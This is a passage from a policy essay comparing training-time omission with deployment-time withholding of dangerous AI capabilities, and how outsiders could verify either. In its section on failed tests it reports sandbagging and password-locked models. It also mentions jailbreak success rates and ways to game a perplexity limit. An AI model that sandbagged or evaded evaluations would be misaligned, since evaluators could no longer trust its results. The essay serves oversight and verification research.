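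The lag limits what omission achieves in the same way. If a developer had left exploit writing out of its models in April, attackers would have had one fewer source of it, but by autumn that would have made little difference to them.

### GPT-2 and LaMDA

Two older cases show how quickly companies respond once a rival releases what they have withheld. In both, the company already had the model, so response times for capabilities that were never trained have to come from people who started without a model.

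OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019. It published only a much smaller version at first, because it feared that people would use the full one for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August. On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a full-size copy they had trained themselves, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November and wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

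The students' release removed most of whatever protection the restriction gave, since anyone could now download a similar model. OpenAI could have published its own the same afternoon, but it kept to its planned staged release and waited 75 days. The copy may have brought the last stage forward, though OpenAI had little money at stake in GPT-2 and no customers to lose.

Google presented its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the public, apart from a small test app in 2022, largely because the model could state falsehoods or say offensive things under Google's name. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on a smaller version of LaMDA, 68 days later. Bard then made a factual error about a space telescope in a Google advertisement, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google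 opened Bard to a public waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

Google stopped holding back LaMDA even though its original reason for restraint still applied. ChatGPT made delay bad for Google's business, but it did not make Google's model any more truthful. The case also shows that lifting a deployment restriction can take much longer than the technical step suggests. Google had the weights, but it still needed a product, tests and enough machines to serve the public. A company that already sells a model behind a classifier, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now, has all of that and could respond much faster.

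Those who had no model took longer. The students published their copy 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, working from a published description. Apple had no comparable chatbot when ChatGPT appeared and shipped its first set of generative features nearly 23 months later, although it had never held back for safety reasons and is slow to enter many markets. Both were building whole models, whereas a developer that has left out one subject would need to add only that subject. The retraining experiments suggest that it could restore factual knowledge in far less time than the students or Apple took.

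### What the companies' policies allow

The largest American developers have safety policies that account for rivals' releases. The three policies differ in what a rival's release can change and in how openly the company must act.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause, under which OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and support that claim with evidence.

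The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but how much it requires depends on the rival. If the rival has a classifier that works fairly well, OpenAI has to keep a better one. If the rival has published open weights with no effective safeguards, almost any restriction would be more protective, so the condition that overall risk must not rise becomes almost the only real constraint on OpenAI.

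A rival's release can lower the safeguards OpenAI requires for its own model, but it cannot change how OpenAI classifies that model, at least in biology. The framework measures a model's help to a novice against the tools available in 2021, so the model still counts as dangerous however many others can do the same. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra doesn't mention lowering safeguards in response to a rival. The clause that allows this dates from April 2025 and may be dropped in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

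Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, is less specific. It lists what the company considers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, including what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The clause does not require Google to announce that it has relied on this argument, or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google also states that some protections lose much of their value to society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. That is true, but every developer can cite it as a reason to wait for the others.

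Anthropic changed its policy before any rival had matched Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

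The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The prospect of less careful rivals weakened the commitment before any particular release by one of them.

The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what depends on them. It plans to keep its classifiers and access controls for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Its conditional promises depend on where Anthropic stands:

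- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model that can largely automate AI research, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- If every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to.
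- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but won't necessarily delay. This promise is not limited to models that can automate research.

The policy makes no promise to delay in what seems the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then. The first promise also depends on the company's judgement of its lead, so a rival's announcement could end it overnight, even if the rival's model is not as good as it sounds.

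Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve such policies, all of which predate Anthropic's and Google's current ones, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively over time. For example, if five companies in turn each accept a release that raises the existing risk by 5%, and each considers that increase small, the risk rises by 28% in total even though every company has followed its own rule.

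The idea behind these clauses is still sound. Blocking a hospital's security team from a skill that criminals can download for free does harm and prevents very little. A company that could never take rivals into account would end up with rules that protect nobody, and would probably abandon them all at once instead of adjusting them in public.

### Which restraint gives way first

A company can lift a deployment gate faster than it can retrain a model to add a missing capability, and the clauses at OpenAI and Google give those companies a justification in advance. Even a few weeks' delay can matter, because first impressions of a rival's model are often wrong. A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes published an assessment which found that the model could not write a single full exploit on their test. A company that could respond within an hour might have acted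 on the headlines before that assessment came out, whereas one that needed a month would have had time to read it.

A decision to leave a capability out of training lasts only until the next training run, when the company has to decide again. Anthropic released Opus 5 eight weeks after Opus 4.8. At that pace, a developer under pressure from a rival's release can include the missing tasks in its next run without reversing its last decision, and nobody outside the company would see a restriction being lifted.

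Written promises not to build something have not proved especially durable either. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development but kept its deployment safeguards for biology. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI paused part of the work, and within two weeks it was reported to be rewriting the framework. The rewrite does not break a promise, because OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model got that far. Still, a commitment to forgo a capability is hardest to keep just as the capability comes within reach.

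The two restraints also differ in how easily a company can recover from a mistake. A company that panics and releases a withheld capability can withdraw it a week later, as long as the weights have not left its machines, though it can't undo what users did in the meantime. If a company instead trains a capability it had left out, it then has dangerous weights to guard or delete, and it usually comes to rely on withholding the capability at deployment.

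The best argument against omission is that once an open model can do everything a developer left out, the omission keeps the capability only from the developer's own customers. Some of those customers will be defenders, who need help most urgently just after attackers have gained a new tool. A company that withheld the capability can give it to them within days, but one that omitted it has to start training, and its customers may turn to somebody else's open model, as Hugging Face did in July.

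A rival's release also makes withholding less risky, because stolen weights do less harm when the thief could have downloaded something similar. In the worked example, where a leak would do 1,000 of harm, withholding was better than omission by 3. If an equivalent open model cuts the harm from a leak to 100, that margin grows to 12. A developer that expects a rival to publish a capability within months therefore has less reason to leave it out, at least if customers want the capability.

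If a capability has few legitimate users, a developer loses almost nothing by continuing to leave it out after a rival releases a model that has it. For example, a developer that left out the details of how to enhance a pathogen would gain no customers by adding them after the rival's release. Leaving them out also avoids giving attackers a second, perhaps better, source.

A developer that withholds hacking skills at deployment can match its restrictions to what a rival has released. When Kimi K3's weights came out, a company could have argued for letting its customers use its model for the kind of network testing K3 could sometimes complete, while still blocking the full browser exploits on which K3 had scored zero. As open models improved, it could have decided whether to relax the limits further. Leaving out training gives much less precise control, as the spillover into Opus 5 and Kimi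 K3.1 Pro showed. A developer that later adds the training back cannot be confident that the model will stop at the intended level of skill.

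## Which restraint outsiders can verify

A safety policy that depends on rivals' actions works only if the company knows what those rivals have done. Regulators and customers face the same problem, because a company that says it has held something back has an interest in being believed.

To confirm that a developer omitted a capability, an outsider would need to establish that:

- the material that teaches the capability was absent from training
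- the finished model lacks the capability
- no other model the developer holds has it.

To confirm that a developer is withholding a capability, an outsider would need to establish that:

- the gate stops people from getting the capability
- the gate stays on after the test
- the gate covers every route to the weights, including those that employees, contractors and the company's own AI agents use.

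It is hard for outsiders to confirm that a company never trained a capability, because they mostly have to show that something doesn't exist, and examining one model teaches them nothing about a second one on another machine. They can test a deployment restriction by trying to get past it, but the company can change it overnight, and they can't see most of the internal routes to the capability.

### Arguments from inability and from safeguards

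A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues distinguish inability arguments from control arguments. In an inability argument, a developer argues that its model lacks the dangerous capability. In a control argument, it argues that safeguards prevent harm even if the model has the capability. Never training the capability, if it works, supports an inability argument, while withholding it at deployment requires a control argument.

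*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm through hacking. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model to cause such harm. For each one, it chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, decides how to run them, and links the results to the original claim. The argument fails if the list misses a kind of attack, or if real attackers have better tools than the testers did.

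*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hires experts to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort they need. The developer uses that figure to model how many would-be attackers would give up, and keeps updating the estimate while the product is on sale. An argument based on safeguards therefore needs continual renewal. An argument that a fixed set of weights lacks a capability lasts longer, although better testing methods or further training by someone else can still overturn it.

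Anthropic makes both arguments about Claude Opus 5. In the system card, it treats the model as able to significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it relies on classifiers and access controls to prevent that. For new kinds of weapon, it argues that the model isn't capable enough. Anthropic also writes that whether a model has crossed a danger threshold matters less once protections are in place, so it may discuss that question in less detail. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it can leave outsiders knowing less about the capabilities being withheld.

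### Checking the training records

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask how a developer could prove which data produced a given set of weights. They call any method for doing this a proof of training data. In their version, the developer gives an auditor the training data in the order it was used, the code, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then checks in several ways whether the record is genuine.

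1. **Starting point.** The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise it could start from weights close to the finished model and invent a harmless history for them.
2. **Retraining.** The auditor picks a few segments of the run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the developer's. Small differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the auditor has to allow some tolerance.
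3. **Memorisation.** A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. The auditor looks for this effect in a sample of the documents from each segment.

The memorisation score for a document *d* is

*M*(*d*) = average loss on unseen text − loss on *d*

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have used the document. If it doesn't jump for many documents in a segment, the developer probably skipped them.

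The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. In experiments on two language models, they detected a wide range of faked records, including those produced by every attack then known against an earlier scheme, proof of learning. Choi and colleagues present the checks as an initial proposal and do not claim they are provably robust.

The memorisation check is poorly suited to verifying an omission, because it can reveal that a developer skipped documents it claimed to use, whereas the auditor wants to know whether the developer used documents it didn't declare. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes the same problem for a public data trust that wants to confirm that a developer used only the trust's data. The developer might train on its private collection first and on the trust's data afterwards. Committing to the starting weights should rule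 this out, but a developer could still add a small amount of extra material in the middle of a training run.

Retraining can catch such additions, because extra documents change the resulting weights. But it takes too much compute to do for more than a few segments, and Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient check will almost certainly miss differences of a few documents. The data on a whole subject can also be small enough to hide: the attempt to restore the missing biology in *Deep Ignorance* used 300 million tokens, against 550 billion in the original training. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints during a run of that size, the 300 million tokens would fit into a single segment, and an auditor who retrained ten segments at random would have a 1% chance of picking it. The checks that need less compute might still flag an unusual jump in the weights.

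Researchers have since improved the retraining check. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got three kinds of Nvidia chip to produce identical weights by training at higher precision and sharing a record of how the numbers were rounded. With exact replication, the check no longer has to allow for small differences, which could have concealed a small addition to the training, but someone still has to repeat the segment that contains the addition. The language model they tested was GPT-2 with 117 million weights, and commercial models are thousands of times larger.

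Cryptography could let outsiders check a training run without repeating any of it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove mathematically that each training step followed the rules, without revealing the data. For a model with 10 million weights, one step took 15 minutes to prove. A large run has hundreds of thousands of steps, each far bigger, so the method is nowhere near practical for commercial models.

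Secrecy is a more immediate obstacle, because the auditor in the 2023 protocol sees the developer's data and weights. An appendix to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests giving the auditor only hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. The developer sends the files to a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster runs the auditor's checks, so the auditor can learn the result without seeing the files.

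Even a perfect proof of what data a model was trained on would leave two gaps. First, the auditor would still have to judge whether anything among trillions of tokens teaches the capability, which is the same sorting problem the developer had. Second, the proof covers only one set of weights. A developer could copy a checkpoint, train the copy on the dangerous material, and give the auditor a truthful record of the original.

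### Monitoring the chips

Monitoring computing power could help find such hidden models. Under Shavit's main proposal, AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained every fingerprint on those chips. Tracking chip sales would make it hard to stockpile unregistered chips.

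Without those records, monitoring computing power reveals little about what a model learned. A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

and nothing in it depends on the subject of the text. A model uses the same computing power to read a virology paper as a cookbook of the same length. Someone who watches only electricity use and chip activity can tell that a company trained something large, but not whether it filtered the data.

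Small training runs are also easy to miss. By the same formula, the retraining attempt in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/1,800 of the computation of the original training. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model in less than a day on a single chip. Monitoring could make it hard to train a second large model from scratch in secret, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the developer had retrained a filtered model.

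Even the large runs may be smaller than regulators expect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only above that threshold. A monitor that ignored every run below it would have missed those models.

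### A ban without inspectors

Governments have already tried to ban weapons development with little means of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but it has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway.

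In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, which showed that the spores had escaped from there. The accident gave outsiders some of their best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

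The treaty is also hard to check because it lets members keep dangerous agents for protective work such as vaccine research, so finding anthrax in a laboratory does not prove a violation. An AI developer has a similar reason to keep the documents its filter rejected, since it can use them to train a classifier. Treaty members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and security secrets at risk.

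Verifying that a developer never trained a capability should be easier in one respect than verifying similar restraint in weapons research. The developer can keep an exact record of a training run and let someone repeat parts of it, which a weapons laboratory can't do with its past experiments. But the record only helps outsiders check the runs the developer discloses.

### What a failed test proves

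Records can't establish whether a model has a capability, so an evaluator also has to test the model. If the model writes a working exploit, it has that capability, but if it fails, the evaluator learns only that it failed under those conditions.

Testers can miss a capability by chance. The British and American institutes saw no exploit with full code execution from Kimi K3 in 41 tasks. Even if the tasks were a fair sample and the testers did everything right, a model that succeeded 7% of the time would fail all 41 about one time in 20. A 7% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can run the model thousands of times.

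According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of its harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and a developer can't know what harness someone will build next year.

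A model can also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while doing normally on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide particular capabilities unless the user supplied a password. A dishonest developer could do the same before an inspection. A model might conceivably sandbag unprompted, though Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found no case of it.

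Fine-tuning is a good way to expose a hidden skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the skill fully. When the testers could only score answers, reinforcement learning often worked. Both methods are less reliable for skills the testers couldn't demonstrate themselves, which is a problem for the capabilities that worry people most.

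An evaluator who wants strong evidence that a model lacks a skill therefore needs to be able to train the model as well as question it. Even then, the evaluator can conclude only that restoring the skill takes more than a certain amount of data and computing power. Certifying this would still be useful, because an attacker with a small budget would face roughly the same obstacle, and a later tester could repeat the attempt with more resources.

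### What a test of the gate proves

Outsiders can in some ways check a restriction applied at deployment more easily than they can check that a capability was never trained. Anyone with an account can try to get past the restriction on a hosted model without seeing the training data, and another tester can send the same requests later. A single working jailbreak proves that the restriction can be bypassed.

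Testers need to attack safeguards repeatedly because a single attempt provides little evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that, for models released between April 2024 and July 2025, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have succeeded about 7% of the time, so a tester who tried once would usually have concluded that the safeguards worked.

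The result also applies only to the gate that was running that day. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute broke them, and Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in July, so the earlier tests of both models were run on gates that have since changed. Both changes tightened the gates, but a company could loosen one just as quickly. An outside group could check for this by running a fixed set of requests every day from ordinary accounts, so the company couldn't give the testers special treatment.

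Outside testing covers only the access that the public has to a model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. Customers can't reach that version or find out through testing who can. The group that used Mythos Preview without permission reportedly got in through a contractor, and even many attempts to jailbreak the public product would not have revealed that.

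### Open weights and hosted models

How much an outsider can check therefore depends on how the developer releases the model.

| What an outsider wants to know | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model have the capability? | Anyone with the hardware can test it and fine-tune it | The gate gets in the way unless the company lifts it |
| Was the material absent from training? | Only if the developer also publishes its data | Only if the company opens its records |
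| Does the gate work? | The developer has no lasting gate to test | Anyone with an account can try |
| Will today's result still hold tomorrow? | The weights won't change, though testing methods may improve | The company can change the model or the gate |
| Does the developer hold a more capable model? | The published file can't show this | The public service can't show this |

Open weights help outsiders verify that a capability was left out, because they can test the exact file that attackers will have. Solaiman said that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. Moonshot hasn't published its exploit test, so outsiders can't rerun it, but they can run other tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro and try to restore what the company left out. K2 Horizon's developers published its training data as well as its weights, so anyone can search the data for dangerous documents.

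An outside tester often can't tell whether a hosted model lacks a skill or is blocked from using it. Anthropic tells users when Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5, but a company that didn't disclose such a switch could make a capable model appear to lack the skill. Testers can find out on their own what the public can get from a hosted model, but they need the company's help to find out what the model can do.

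### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can check some claims only with inside access, because only the company has the records and the unreleased models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Both companies announced their first such arrangements that autumn.

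Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and publish their conclusions.

According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic withholds some information from evaluators, such as customer data, legally privileged material, and the internal design of its models. Anthropic says it keeps the design secret because evaluators also work with other companies, so the information might leak, and because it seldom matters for judging risk. Anthropic may still share it where it does matter.

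Training data is not among those examples. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators will be able to observe models as they are trained and speak directly to employees. The METR team could therefore probably find out what a filter removed, whether a stronger version of the model still exists, and who can use it. That would help verify the parts of both restraints that outside testing can't, although six people can't check every file in a large company.

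METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR may say publicly how much access it had.

Redactions can leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers have to trust METR's account of what the evidence shows, which is better than trusting Anthropic's but not the same as seeing the evidence themselves.

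Access to private data seems to change what evaluators conclude. METR used such data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR wrote its earlier review under older terms that let Anthropic veto it, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic redacted nothing. According to 春夏冬, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' own misbehaviour was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and not because of alignment training or safeguards, and they found the argument from safeguards much less convincing. Unpublished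 examples of past incidents also led them to believe that Anthropic's internal monitoring was weaker than they would have thought from public information. The review concerned AI acting on its own, but a company also needs good internal monitoring to catch an employee who misuses a withheld model.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, is reviewing the chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August risk report. For an earlier pilot review, it received an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months.

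Funding may limit some evaluators' independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access, to find out whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.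 The programme also covers safeguards and monitoring, which bear directly on withholding. Neither Apollo's nor Transluce's stated task includes checking whether OpenAI left a capability out of training.

The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That is reasonable for a flaw in a deployment safeguard, since publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers. There is less reason to wait if an assessor finds that a company still holds a model it claimed not to have.

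Safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access doesn't meet Altman's pledge. A visit of a few weeks or months is especially inadequate for checking a deployment gate, because the company can change the gate the day after the assessors leave.

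### A training limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In effect, developers would leave capabilities beyond the current limit out of their models until they could show that they could withhold them safely.

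Such an agreement needs a measurement that rivals can trust. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p* at each of *T* positions, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is easy to measure, and measuring it doesn't require building a dangerous test.

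Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

Kimi K3.1 Pro supports his first and last points. It is much better than K3 at writing exploits, but both were built from the same pretrained model, so a limit on how well that model predicts text would have allowed both or neither.

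The test also looks easy to game. To appear further below the limit, a developer could leave text resembling the test out of its training data, or submit a version tuned for conversation, since such tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A neutral body could reduce the problem by keeping the test text secret and specifying which version each company must measure. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so they would need to compare results per character instead of per token.

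Perplexity may work better for checking a narrow omission than for limiting capability in general. Several of the filtering experiments used similar measures to estimate how much a model knew about a removed subject. An auditor could measure how much worse a model predicts recent virology papers than other biology papers, and compare that gap with an unfiltered model's. Poor prediction would not prove that the knowledge was absent, because methods such as DETER train a model to predict the removed text badly. The auditor would still need to fine-tune the model and see how quickly its predictions improved.

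OpenAI has also released figures on how its models' perplexity has changed over time, which Mowshowitz calls "an excellent sign". Each company measured its own models. An independent comparison would require running the same unseen text through both companies' models, including unreleased ones, and METR already has staff working with both.
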